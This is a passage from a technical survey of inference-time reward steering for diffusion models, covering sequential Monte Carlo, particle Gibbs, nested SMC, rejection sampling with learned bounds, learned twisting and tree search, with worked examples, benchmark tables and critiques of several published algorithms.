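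Averaged over all possible draws, picking one of the final four texts by weight gives AB 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the base model and 50 percent for the target. Drawing four finished texts and weighting them only at the end gives AB 27 percent of the time. Even with perfect value estimates, four particles close only about half of the gap between the base model and the target, and most of that gain comes from having four texts to choose from.

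### What fails with few particles

If a few particles have most of the weight, resampling discards nearly all the others. Kim recorded the effective sample size while steering a DNA model with 20 particles. At a selection temperature of 0.1, it stayed near 3 for most of the run. At 2.0 it never fell below 18, so selection had little effect. No constant temperature suited the whole run, because the spread of the value changes was 3.7 times larger in the first fifth of the steps than in the last.

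Resampling loses variety even when the weights are equal. With four equal weights, each particle has a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of leaving no copy. After about six rounds on average, all four particles descend from a single ancestor, so in masked text they share every token that ancestor had already revealed. A sampler that resamples at each of 50 steps will usually end with texts that differ only in their later tokens.

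The effective sample size does not detect duplicates, because resampling resets the weights, and four identical copies with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. Some diversity measures also miss them. In Kim's DNA runs, selection lowered the average difference between two sequences only from 73 to 72 percent of positions, probably because most pairs came from separate runs. But the difference between a sequence and its nearest neighbour fell from 62 to 0.4 percent.

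In Kim's results for ordinary SMC with a gradient-guided proposal, resampling less often preserves variety but weakens the steering. The proposal scores 6.35 without any selection.

| Steps between resampling | Predicted gene activity | Distinct sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.85 | 49 |
| 2 | 6.51 | 62 |
| 4 | 6.49 | 85 |
| 8 | 6.35 | 100 |

By the time nearly all the sequences are distinct, the gain from selection is gone.

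Copies of a particle need fresh noise to become different outputs. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025), which adapts SMC to flow models (relatives of diffusion models that usually generate deterministically), allows either a deterministic or a randomised step. With the deterministic step, two copies follow the same path to the same image, so resampling can only choose among the N starting noises. Copying is useful only with a randomised sampler, and Yoon and colleagues note that a flow model can be converted to one with the same distribution at every noise level.

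### Three starting points

The general recipe for diffusion is Feynman–Kac (FK) Steering, from *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, and it is named after the mathematical theory behind such weights. It allows the weights to use any positive factors, called potentials, whose product along a path is exp(r/α). The change in value is one choice, but when the reward is bounded, a particle that reaches the maximum early can't improve further, so later steps don't increase its weight.

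An alternative bases each potential on the particle's highest reward estimate so far and divides out the excess at the end. In tests on Stable Diffusion models, this matched prompts better but could produce less varied images. This may be because the potentials compound. The tests resampled at four intermediate points and once at the end. If a particle's estimate stays at r throughout, the four intermediate potentials multiply to exp(4r/α), as if the temperature were a quarter of its nominal value. The final weight corrects for this with a factor of exp(−3r/α), but by then a small population has already lost most of its low-reward particles.

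FK Steering needs no gradients, so it works on text. With eight particles, it raised a small masked model's share of toxic outputs from 0.3 to 64.7 percent.

The older Twisted Diffusion Sampler, from Wu, Trippe and Naesseth's *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023), uses gradients to generate images or proteins that meet a condition. Running the base model and weighting only the finished outputs would work in principle, but unsteered outputs are unlikely to fit the condition (*Conditioning diffusion models by explicit forward-backward bridging*, 2024). The Twisted Diffusion Sampler instead moves each particle by the gradient of the plug-in estimate and includes the proposal correction in the weight, so the gradient's bias does not affect the result in the limit of infinitely many particles. If the gradient predicts the change in value well, the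 two factors of the weight nearly cancel and the weights stay almost equal. Wu and colleagues found improvements over uncorrected guidance with as few as two particles.

The gradients are slow to compute. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FK Steering took 8.1 seconds with the base model as the proposal and 55 seconds with a gradient-guided proposal, and the GenEval score rose only from 0.54 to 0.56.

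SVDD, Li and colleagues' method, tries several next states for each sample and continues from one of them. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* describes the version that always keeps the best candidate, equivalent to a temperature of zero. In the two-token example with exact values and many candidates, that version would produce AB every time. SVDD doesn't resample across separate samples, so a sample that starts badly keeps using compute until the end.

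### Better proposals

Weights vary less if the proposal already favours promising states. Ou and colleagues derive the proposal that minimises the variance of each weight:

$$q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\propto p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\exp\!\big(\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\alpha\big)$$

With this proposal, the weight depends only on the particle's previous state, not on the next state it drew. If the values are exact, the proposal is the exact guided step and every weight is 1. In the two-token example, the effective sample size would then stay at 4.

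Normalising this proposal requires a sum over all possible next texts, so Ou and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first assumes that the reward is linear in the tokens and uses its gradient. The second trains a network to propose the next state by minimising the variance of the log-weights, which is zero only for the optimal proposal. Another small network estimates the average log-weight at each time, so that the proposal network can be trained on each step separately.

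Both were tested on steering a small masked model toward toxic text. The table gives the share of outputs that the steering classifier and a held-out classifier each labeled toxic. Perplexity under GPT-2 XL measures fluency (lower is better).

| Particles | Method | Steering classifier (%) | Second classifier (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | 0.8 | 5.2 | 121 |
| 1 | Gradient proposal | 58.0 | 58.3 | 217 |
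| 1 | Learned proposal | 63.7 | 75.7 | 132 |
| 8 | Best-of-N | 6.3 | 16.7 | 127 |
| 8 | SMC, base proposal | 26.7 | 40.0 | 132 |
| 8 | SMC, gradient proposal | 95.0 | 86.3 | 132 |
| 8 | SMC, learned proposal | 100.0 | 99.7 | 148 |

The gradient proposal alone made the text much less fluent, but with eight weighted particles the perplexity was close to the base model's. The proposal correction probably explains much of the improvement, because it gives a low weight to texts that the base model would rarely write. The learned proposal is the most effective, but it has to be trained for each reward, which loses one of the main advantages of steering. Its texts were also more repetitive: 44 percent of their words were distinct, compared with 56 percent for the base model.

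Kim compared several of these methods on the DNA task, giving each 20 particles or candidates and running the competing methods at their default settings. The second column gives the share of sequences that passed a DNA accessibility test that no method used for steering.

| Method | Predicted gene activity | Passed held-out test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1.81 | 6.8 |
| SMC, base proposal | 4.26 | 30.9 |
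| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | 4.48 | 36.6 |
| SVDD | 5.30 | 29.3 |
| SMC, Ou and colleagues' gradient proposal | 5.71 | 41.8 |
| GILC, gradient guidance without selection | 6.21 | 83.8 |

A good gradient was more effective here than selection among 20 candidates. Selection also isn't reliably better than best-of-N. On a protein task in the same study, plain SMC reached a predicted stability of 0.37, while best-of-N reached 0.51.

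### Better starting noise

An image sampler adds less and less fresh noise as it goes, so late steps leave little room for steering. Yoon and colleagues point out that the gradient term in the usual SMC proposal is multiplied by the variance of that noise and fades with it. Their Ψ-Sampler therefore spends part of its compute on the starting noise, drawing it from

$$\tilde p(x_T)\propto p(x_T)\,\exp\!\big(r(\hat x_0(x_T))/\alpha\big)$$

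before ordinary SMC takes over. The estimate at pure noise is poor for most diffusion models, but some recent image models follow straighter paths, so their first prediction is much clearer. The initial tilt also fits the weights above. It supplies the factor $\exp(\hat v_T/\alpha)$ that the starting noise needs, so the particles can begin with equal weights.

Drawing from this distribution is difficult because the starting noise of FLUX, a large image model, has 65,536 dimensions. A standard method, Langevin sampling, repeatedly moves the noise a little way up the gradient, adds a random step and then accepts or rejects the result. To keep the acceptance rate reasonable, its step size has to shrink with the cube root of the dimension, which here means steps about 40 times smaller than in one dimension. Ψ-Sampler uses a variant called preconditioned Crank–Nicolson Langevin. With step size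 ε and fresh Gaussian noise z, it proposes

$$x'=\frac{(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4})\,x+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha}\nabla r(\hat x_0(x))}{1+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}}$$

Without the reward term, this step leaves the standard Gaussian distribution unchanged at any step size, because $(1-\varepsilon/4)^2+\varepsilon=(1+\varepsilon/4)^2$. The accept-or-reject test then only has to correct for the reward, so the steps can stay large in high dimensions.

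Yoon and colleagues tested the method on placing objects in given boxes, drawing a given number of objects and making images more attractive. It scored higher on the guiding reward than SMC with random starting noise in all three tasks, and higher than SMC started from the best few of many random draws. It matched or beat the other methods on rewards not used for steering.

### Particle Gibbs

Plain SMC makes one pass, and the only way to reduce its error is to add particles. Particle Gibbs instead repeats SMC with a small population. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* applies particle Gibbs to masked diffusion language models.

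The sampler keeps one complete path from the previous pass as a reference. It runs SMC with k − 1 new particles plus the reference, which is weighted with the others but always survives resampling. At the end, it samples one of the k paths according to their weights as the next reference. With two or more particles and exact values, the distribution of the references converges to the target over repeated passes, so accuracy can improve without using more memory.

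The published pseudocode appears to mistakenly count the reward twice. It resamples the finished texts by their last change in value, which completes the tilt by exp(r/α), and then picks the next reference with probability proportional to exp(r/α) again. A literal implementation would converge to the target for half the stated temperature. Picking the reference uniformly after the resampling would correct this.

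The main test used the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA on GSM8K. LLaDA wrote its answers from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens, and a reward model scored the solution after each block, so the sampler didn't have to guess the masked tokens. With 16 particles in total, SMC answered 92.3 percent of the questions correctly, and two passes of particle Gibbs with eight particles each answered 93.3 percent. An adaptive version stops as soon as an answer's reward exceeds a threshold. It reached 90.1 percent with an average of 2.9 particles, compared with 88.6 percent for SMC with four. Stopping early makes sense for mathematics, where any correct answer will do, but the answers no longer follow the target distribution.

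Particle Gibbs reserves one particle for the reference, which is wasteful with few particles and a single pass. When the reward was grammatical acceptability and the sampler scored random completions, a single pass of particle Gibbs with four particles succeeded 29.8 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for SMC and 71.3 percent for best-of-N. With 64 particles, particle Gibbs reached 89.4 percent and SMC 83.1 percent, but best-of-N still led with 95.8 percent. Particle Gibbs and SMC both rose above 97 percent when the sampler scored completions found by beam search and the base sampler could remask tokens, so much of the shortfall came from noisy value estimates.

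### Nested SMC

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues published a sampler for masked text in August 2026 that approximates the optimal proposal by trial and error. For each particle, nested SMC draws M trial steps from the base model and gives each an inner weight

$$u_j=\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1}^{(j)})-\hat v_t(x_t)}{\alpha}\right)$$

It continues from one trial, chosen with probability proportional to $u_j$, and gives the particle the average of all M inner weights.

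This average is an unbiased estimate of the weight under the optimal proposal. The particle continues from trial j with probability $u_j/\sum_k u_k$ and has weight $\sum_k u_k/M$, so their product is $u_j/M$. Summed over the M trials, the expected weight on each possible next state is therefore proportional to its base probability times its inner weight, as in ordinary SMC. At the first step of the two-token example with M = 2, the trials are one A and one B half the time, and the particle then has weight 1 and continues with A with probability 0.72. A quarter of the time, both trials are A and the weight is 1.44. The expected weight on A is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.72, which equals A's base probability times its inner weight, 0.5 × 1.44.

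The trials need no extra passes through the masked model, because one pass gives the token probabilities for all of them. The fully adapted version computes the averages before deciding which particles to copy. A particle copied three times can then continue from three different trials, which preserves more variety.

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also found an error in the nested SMC algorithm in the 2025 review by Uehara and colleagues. Its weights use the value of the new state but don't divide by the value of the old one, so the intermediate values no longer cancel. In the two-token example, AB would receive a weight of 2.6 × 9 along its path instead of 9. Even with infinitely many particles, the sampler would then generate AB 60 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. It would also generate AA 2.6 times as often as BB, although the target gives AA and BB equal probability.

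The error also mattered in practice. With eight particles, eight trials each and four completions per value estimate, the uncorrected algorithm made 20 percent of texts toxic, compared with 70 percent for the corrected one. Without the division, the algorithm counts a particle's early value again at every later step, so over 50 steps a lucky early estimate can probably decide which particles survive.

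A second test rewarded fluency, measured as low perplexity under GPT-2 XL. The particle methods used four particles, nested SMC tried eight candidate steps per particle, and each value estimate averaged four completions. The number of model passes follows the stated budget for 50 steps, and the number of reward evaluations follows from these settings.

| Method | Perplexity | Masked-model passes | Reward evaluations |
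|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.3 | 50 | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 55.5 | 200 | 4 |
| SMC | 49.0 | 200 | about 800 |
| Nested SMC | 42.3 | 200 | about 6,400 |

Nested SMC is clearly the best method when compute is measured in masked-model passes, but that measure leaves out the reward evaluations. These account for nearly all the compute, because GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and the masked model has about 170 million. With the same total compute, best-of-N could draw close to a thousand texts instead of four.

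The baseline figures may also have been carried over from an earlier test. They are 85.3, 55.5 and 49.0, identical to those published for FK Steering in 2025, and three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The earlier test used shorter texts, about 1,000 denoising steps and a different version of GPT-2 as the reward. If the figures were carried over, the baselines used about 20 times as many model passes as the table shows, on a different task. The earlier test also included best-of-N with eight texts, which reached 46.9 and so beat SMC with four particles. The toxicity experiments are better evidence that nested SMC improves on plain SMC, because they compared the methods under one set-up.

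### Dropping the proposal correction

When guidance is strong, the ratio p/q can vary so much between particles that it dominates the weights. VGAS combines gradient-guided steps with selection and leaves the ratio out. Kim proves that, at a fixed selection temperature, the samples then converge to

$$\pi(x_0)\propto q_\gamma(x_0)\,\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)$$

where $q_\gamma$ is the distribution that the guided steps would produce alone and γ is the guidance scale. The reward therefore acts twice, once through the guidance and once through the weights. With the correction, the target is the usual one whatever the value of γ.

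Kim argues that the new target is still approximately a tilt of the base model by the reward, at a stronger temperature:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{eff}}}\approx\frac1\alpha+\kappa\gamma$$

Here κ is a positive constant that depends on the gradient estimator. I checked this on the two-token example with α = 1 and γ = 1. Adding the exact gradient of the average reward to the logits gives the first token a 0.63 probability of being A, and B then follows A with probability 0.34. The table compares the resulting target with the ordinary target at two temperatures. I chose the temperature 0.71 to match the share of AB.

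| Text | Target at α = 1 | Target without the correction | Target at α = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.222 | 0.156 | 0.130 |
| BB | 0.222 | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| AB | 0.500 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| BA | 0.056 | 0.027 | 0.032 |

The approximation is good here, with a total variation distance of 0.026 between the last two columns. But it misses the difference between AA and BB, which have the same reward and base probability. Guidance toward AB favours any text that begins with A, so AA becomes 1.4 times as likely as BB, or 2.1 times as likely at γ = 3.1.

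The theorem gives little assurance for long outputs. Its error bound grows with the length of the sequence, and reducing γ doesn't make the bound smaller relative to the term κγr, because both shrink in proportion to γ. Kim acknowledges that the theorem doesn't guarantee a small relative error or predict κ. The full VGAS method departs further from a single temperature, because at each step it divides the value changes by their current spread. The estimates then no longer cancel along a path, and the target depends on how a text was generated as well as on its reward.

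On a 64 × 64 grid with a known target, VGAS reached an earth-mover distance of 0.025 from the target, compared with 0.016 for a sample from the target itself and 0.124 for SMC. This is encouraging, but each output has only two coordinates. On DNA, VGAS reached a predicted activity of 7.33, and 99 percent of its sequences passed the held-out test, so omitting the correction can work very well when the goal is a high reward. A user who needs samples at a stated α should keep the correction. It makes the weights more uneven but needs no extra passes through the model, because the guided step already provides both probabilities in the ratio.

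## Rejection sampling, tree search and learned look-ahead

SMC compares particles with one another, so it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Rejection sampling compares each candidate with a fixed standard, so it can take exact guided steps with a single sample. Tree search and learned twisting functions keep information about intermediate states from one run to the next, which ordinary SMC discards.

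### Rejecting candidates at each step

From the current state $x_t$, the sampler draws a candidate $x_{t-1}$ from the base model's reverse step and accepts it with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-b}{\alpha}\right)$$

where b is an upper bound on the estimated values. After a rejection, it draws a new candidate from the same $x_t$ and repeats until it accepts one. Accepted candidates then occur in proportion to $p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\exp(\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\alpha)$, because the factor $\exp(-b/\alpha)$ is the same for all of them. If the values are exact, this is the exact guided step, and it requires neither a sum over next states nor a gradient. An image sampler applies the same test to its starting noise. As with SMC, the base sampler must add fresh noise at every step.

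The simplest choice for b is the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$, which no soft value can exceed. In the two-token example with α = 1, exp(b/α) is then 9. When A is proposed as the first token, the sampler accepts it with probability 2.6/9 = 0.29. It accepts B with probability 1/9 = 0.11. A makes up 72 percent of accepted first tokens, which is the correct share, but the sampler needs five proposals on average to accept a first token. The second token takes an average of 3.5 proposals after an A and nine after a B. A finished text therefore takes ten proposals on average, compared with two steps for the base model.

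With exact values and this bound, the average cost is the same at every step. By the recursion for soft values, the chance of accepting a candidate from $x_t$ is $\exp((v_t(x_t)-r_{\max})/\alpha)$. The guided sampler visits $x_t$ with probability $p(x_t)\exp(v_t(x_t)/\alpha)/Z$, so averaging the number of proposals over these visits cancels the value and leaves

$$\frac{\exp(r_{\max}/\alpha)}{Z}$$

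which is 9/1.8 = 5 in the example. Rejecting only finished texts would take five complete texts on average, or ten steps, which is the same amount of work. Rejection at every step therefore saves nothing as long as one global bound applies to all states.

Lowering α makes the sampler slower. The example takes 2.5 proposals per step at α = 2, five at α = 1 and nine at α = 0.5. The number approaches ten as α approaches 0, because AB makes up a tenth of the base model's outputs. If the best output were one in a million, the limit would be a million. Madhow and colleagues give a worst-case bound that depends only on α and the range of the reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, it is $e^{1/\alpha}$ proposals per step, or 7.4 at α = 0.5 and 22,000 at α = 0.1.

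### A bound that depends on the current state

The bound can differ between states because it cancels as long as it is the same for all candidates from one state. It only has to be at least as high as the highest value the next step can reach. In the example, the highest exponentiated value after the first token is 2.6, so the sampler can accept every A and 38 percent of the Bs. After a B, both endings have weight 1, so the sampler can accept whichever it proposes first. These bounds reduce the average number of proposals per text from 10 to 4.2, and the samples still follow the target exactly.

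A real sampler can't search all the next states for the highest value. Learnable Chernoff Baselines (LCB), the method of Madhow and colleagues, learns a bound $b_t(x_t)$ and allows candidates to exceed it occasionally. The acceptance probability becomes

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-b_t(x_t)}{\alpha}\right)\right\}$$

and the bound must satisfy

$$\Pr\big[\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})>b_t(x_t)\big]\le\delta$$

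where $x_t$ comes from the steered sampler and $x_{t-1}$ from the base model's next step.

A larger δ allows a lower bound, which reduces the number of proposals but gives too little weight to the most promising candidates, those above the bound, because an acceptance probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose the bound after an A corresponds to an exponentiated value of 3 instead of 9. A candidate exceeds this bound with probability 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.14, so δ = 0.15 would permit the bound. The second token then takes 2.1 proposals instead of 3.5, but it is B only 43 percent of the time instead of 69 percent, and AB's share of the finished texts falls from 50 to 31 percent.

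The learned bound has two parts, a prediction $c_t(x_t)$ of the next state's value and a safety margin. Write $s=(\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-c_t(x_t))/\alpha$ for the error of the prediction and τ for the margin, both in units of α. For any λ > 0, Chernoff's inequality gives

$$\Pr[s\ge\tau]\le e^{-\lambda\tau}\,\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda s}\big]$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the margin

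$$\tau=\frac1\lambda\Big(\log\frac1\delta+\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda s}\big]\Big)$$

Training chooses λ and the prediction so as to minimise

$$J=\frac1\lambda\Big(\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda s}\big]+\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\lambda s}\big]+2\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

The first term penalises predictions that are too low, and the second penalises predictions that are too high. A small J keeps both the sampling error and the number of proposals low.

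If s is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best margin is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$. This is 2.1σ for δ = 0.1 and 1.2σ for δ = 0.5. Since s exceeds these margins only about 2 and 12 percent of the time, the method is more cautious than δ suggests. The margin grows as α falls, because σ is measured in units of α.

Each bound also affects the bounds at later steps, because it changes which states the sampler reaches. Training therefore starts at the noisiest step and uses each new bound to move a set of samples to the next step.

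### Results on LLaDA-8B

Madhow and colleagues tested the method on the three-sentence story task, in which each correct first letter is worth a third of a point. The stories had 32 tokens, δ was 0.5, and both rejection methods used the small value network trained on stories generated by LLaDA. Compute is the number of candidate steps drawn from LLaDA, relative to the number for an unguided story.

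| Method | Average reward | Perfect stories (%) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 52.0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 74.6 | 2.00 |
| Exact rejection, α = 0.5 | 0.822 | 64.4 | 1.56 |
| Exact rejection, α = 0.3 | 0.863 | 70.6 | 1.98 |
| Exact rejection, α = 0.1 | 0.923 | 83.2 | 12.60 |
| Learned bound, α = 0.5 | 0.827 | 65.0 | 1.16 |
| Learned bound, α = 0.3 | 0.885 | 74.2 | 1.21 |
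| Learned bound, α = 0.1 | 0.917 | 81.8 | 1.59 |

The learned bound matched the rewards of exact rejection within the margin of error at every temperature. At α = 0.1, it also produced more perfect stories than best-of-2 while using 20 percent less compute.

Exact rejection is exact only for the estimated values, which were far from accurate. At α = 0.1, a story with two correct letters has 3.6 percent of the weight of a perfect one. Since LLaDA writes a perfect story about half the time, more than 96 percent of the target's stories should be perfect, but exact rejection reached only 83 percent. With exact values, the sampler would also have needed at most 1/0.52 = 1.9 proposals per step instead of 12.6. The likely cause is that the sampler accepts states that can no longer lead to a perfect story, and the global bound then makes it reject nearly every candidate that follows. If two correct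 letters are the best still possible, each further step takes about 28 proposals. A state-dependent bound avoids these long runs of rejections because it falls when the best possible outcome gets worse.

The compute column applies to a closed model that returns one candidate per request. A user who can see LLaDA's token probabilities can draw every candidate for a state from a single pass, because the probabilities don't change after a rejection. Exact rejection at α = 0.1 would then take 32 passes through LLaDA and about 400 through the value network, which is roughly a hundredth of LLaDA's size. The value network's passes add about 13 percent to the computation for an unguided story, while best-of-2 still doubles it. A learned bound is therefore hardly necessary with an open model and a small value network.

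The value network used 5,000 training stories, and the bound needed another 2,500. Fitting the bound took about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU for each temperature. By the table's measure of compute, the method saves the equivalent of 0.41 of a story per story generated, relative to best-of-2, so it must generate about 18,000 stories to offset the compute used for the training data alone.

Madhow and colleagues also ran SMC with the same value network at α = 0.1. SMC's rewards rose only when it resampled more often, which made the final texts more alike. The learned bound's reward distribution was closer to that of exact rejection than SMC's was at every particle count and resampling threshold they tried.

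A second test used 512 prompts asking for a polite refusal, such as turning down a bid. The value network was trained on 410 of them, with 50 completions each, and the other 102 were kept for testing. The bound used the current state's estimated value as its prediction, so only the margin needed fitting. Rewards are measured in standard deviations above the prompt's unguided average.

| Method | Gain in reward | Compute |
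|---|---|---|
| Learned bound, α = 2 | 0.228 | 1.14 |
| Learned bound, α = 1 | 0.359 | 1.30 |
| Learned bound, α = 0.45 | 0.500 | 1.75 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.545 | 2.00 |

The method is most useful for small increases in compute, which best-of-N can't make for a single prompt. Drawing a second completion for 30 percent of the prompts would also take 1.30 times the compute, but the average gain would be only about 0.16.

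### A twisting function learned in limited steps

Rejection sampling uses the value estimate only after drawing a candidate. A twisting function can change the distribution from which candidates are drawn, so that fewer are discarded. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRI-TSMC, which learns such a function over several rounds of sampling. For text, a small network adds a correction to the logit of each token at each masked position. For images, another small network shifts the fresh noise. Both networks initially output zero, so the first round samples from the base model.

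A direct way to train the network is to draw paths from the current proposal, compute each path's importance weight w, and adjust the network to make the high-weight paths more likely. But when the proposal is far from the target, one path may have nearly all the weight, and the network then learns to copy that path.

TRI-TSMC therefore aims each round at an intermediate distribution. Among all distributions of paths q whose KL divergence from the current proposal $q_i$ is at most ε, it chooses the one closest to the target. The solution is

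$$q(\text{path})\propto q_i(\text{path})\;w(\text{path})^{\kappa},\qquad 0<\kappa\le1$$

so the limit only requires raising the weights to a power, which makes them more equal. A one-dimensional search over the sampled paths finds κ. The network is then refitted by weighted likelihood, minimising

$$-\sum_k \hat w_k\,\log q_\theta(\text{path}_k),\qquad \hat w_k=\frac{w_k^{\kappa}}{\sum_j w_j^{\kappa}}$$

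where $q_\theta$ is the proposal that the network with parameters θ defines.

In the first round, the proposal is the base model and the weight is exp(r/α), so the intermediate distribution is the ordinary target at the higher temperature α/κ. For the two-token example with α = 1 and ε = 0.2, κ is 0.68. The weight of AB falls from 9 to 4.5, and AB's share of the texts rises from 10 to 33 percent rather than to 50. If the network learns this distribution exactly, AB's remaining weight is only twice that of the other texts. The original target is then within the limit, so the second round can use it directly.

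The variance of the weights, relative to their squared mean, falls from 1.78 to 0.13 after the first round. Wang and colleagues prove that this variance always shrinks as the proposal moves along the path of intermediate distributions. With lower variance, more of the sampled paths contribute to the next fit, which makes learning more stable.

The theorem assumes that each round reaches its intermediate distribution exactly, but a small network trained on a few paths can only approximate it. The text network also corrects each position separately, which limits how closely it can match any intermediate distribution. Wang and colleagues show that the proposal still moves closer to the target if the fitting error is small enough compared with the ideal gain.

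The published algorithm also appears to count part of the reward twice during training. It resamples the paths as it generates them, which already favours those with high weights, and then applies the full path weights to the paths that remain. Training on paths drawn without resampling would avoid this. The problem should mainly affect efficiency, because the weights in the sampling stage correct for whatever proposal the network provides.

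The text experiments used three rounds of 16 paths, with 120 training updates per round. The image experiments trained the network on four images per prompt, with 200 updates, and then sampled four more. TRI-TSMC scored higher on its main reward than best-of-N and FK Steering with the same total number of paths, although this count leaves out the training updates.

### Reusing rollouts in a tree

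*Diffusion Tree Sampling* trains no network. Its tree of stored rollouts grows by one rollout per round, in four operations:

1. Starting at the root, move to a stored next state with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat v/\alpha)$, and continue until reaching a state that has room for another branch.
2. Draw a new next state from the base model.
3. Run the base model from there to a finished output, storing every state on the way.
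4. Score the output and update the value of each earlier state on the path:

$$\hat v_t(x_t)=\alpha\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1}^{(j)})/\alpha\big)\right)$$

The sum runs over the n next states stored so far. The base model sampled these states, so the unweighted average of their exponentiated values estimates the soft Bellman recursion. In the two-token example, a single rollout from "A, mask" that ends in AA gives this state an estimated exponentiated value of 1. If two of ten branches end in AB and the other eight in AA, the estimate becomes (8 × 1 + 2 × 9)/10 = 2.6, which is the correct value.

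States that receive more visits may have more branches, so computation concentrates on promising regions. When the reward is bounded, every stored state can still be visited again, even after an unlucky first rollout. The paper proves that the samples therefore converge to the target as the number of rollouts grows without limit. Convergence can be slow at low temperatures. If two neighbouring states have estimates that differ by 5 and α is 0.5, the sampler picks the lower one only about once in 22,000 visits.

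Once the tree is complete, drawing a sample just follows stored branches and takes no network passes. But the tree contains a limited number of finished outputs, so a user who draws many samples will get repeats. Building the tree is also less parallel than SMC, because each round depends on values from earlier rounds. An implementation can still process states from the same time step together.

The main test steered unconditional image models with a classifier's log-probability for one class as the reward, so the target was the distribution of images in that class. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images; lower is better. Every method could use up to a million network passes.

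| Method | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the plug-in | 0.359 | 0.486 |
| SMC, base proposal | 0.060 | 0.313 |
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | 0.087 | 0.487 |
| SMC with gradients and a gradual tilt (DAS) | 0.039 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.014 | 0.195 |

The tree search matched the best competing method with as little as a tenth of the compute. Its lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was only about 85 percent accurate. The comparison with real images is useful but indirect, because errors in the base model and the classifier shift the target away from the real images of a class.

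A second version searches for one good output by following the branch with the highest sum of soft value and a bonus for having few visits. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it matched best-of-N on ImageReward with up to five times less compute. When the reward was a model of aesthetic quality, SMC scored higher, but its images no longer matched their prompts well. The search probably avoided this problem because a soft value averages over the base model's outputs, so an improbable output with an extreme reward adds little to it. This protection disappears as α approaches zero, where the soft value becomes the highest reward found so far. The text experiments used that setting because it worked best there, and the outputs were still diverse.

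### Tree search for masked text

Search trees are harder to build for masked text, because most small denoising steps reveal few tokens or none. When *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* sampled several next states from the same text, usually only one or two were distinct.

TReASURe, the method in that paper, jumps to the next moment a token appears. It picks a masked position at random and creates one branch for each of the most probable tokens there, using a single pass through the model. To score a branch, it fills the remaining masked positions with their most probable tokens and scores the result. It then keeps the best few branches. The number kept is the width of the tree and also the number of model passes per step.

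The test generated 128-token texts with a small masked model under four rewards. The competing methods used 1,000 denoising steps.

| Method | Total model passes | Grammatically acceptable (%) | Toxic (%) | Positive (%) | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16,000 | 77.6 | 11.1 | 65.6 | 42.5 |
| FK Steering, 16 particles | 16,000 | 76.4 | 9.7 | 61.3 | 41.6 |
| TReASURe, width 2 | 256 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 98.7 | 15.4 |

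The difference in passes somewhat overstates TReASURe's saving. Best-of-16 could also skip the steps that reveal nothing, which would reduce its total to about 2,000 passes. TReASURe also scores many more completions, about 1,280 with five branches per state (as in one of the paper's ablations), compared with 16 for best-of-16. If scoring a text takes about as much compute as a model pass, TReASURe saves only about a quarter of the compute on grammatical acceptability. Its toxicity results are more impressive, because best-of-16 seldom finds a toxic text.

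A wider tree can lower the final reward, although the paper states a theorem that it never does. Suppose a tree of width 1 follows a branch that looks mediocre halfway through but ends with the highest reward. A tree of width 2 may also keep a second branch whose next two states both look better at that point. Those states then take both places, and the tree drops the branch that would have ended with the highest reward. In the paper's experiments, rewards rose with width or stayed at their maximum. Trying more tokens at each position, with the width fixed at four, did not reliably help.

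TReASURe always keeps the highest-scoring branches, so it has no temperature and does not sample from the target distribution.

### Choosing a method

Best-of-N is the simplest choice when good outputs are common and only one is needed. It requires no training or value estimates. The story task shows how much a second draw can help when half the outputs are already perfect.

Rejection with a state-dependent bound better suits a service that answers many separate requests under one reward. It produces each output independently and adds less compute than a full extra generation, but it needs a value network trained on enough successful outputs. When the model's probabilities are available and scoring a candidate takes little compute, exact rejection can avoid the error from a learned bound.

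For a new reward without a value network, Diffusion Tree Sampling makes sense if the user wants many varied outputs for the same prompt. Its rollouts take a lot of compute, and each new prompt needs a new tree. TRI-TSMC suits smaller compute budgets, especially when the reward has no gradient and ordinary SMC loses most of its particles at each resampling. It also has to learn again when the prompt or the reward changes.

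TReASURe is the most direct option when the goal is a single high-scoring text and the reward model is small. With a large reward model, scoring all of TReASURe's branches could easily take more compute than generating the text.

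## Checking samples against the ideal distribution

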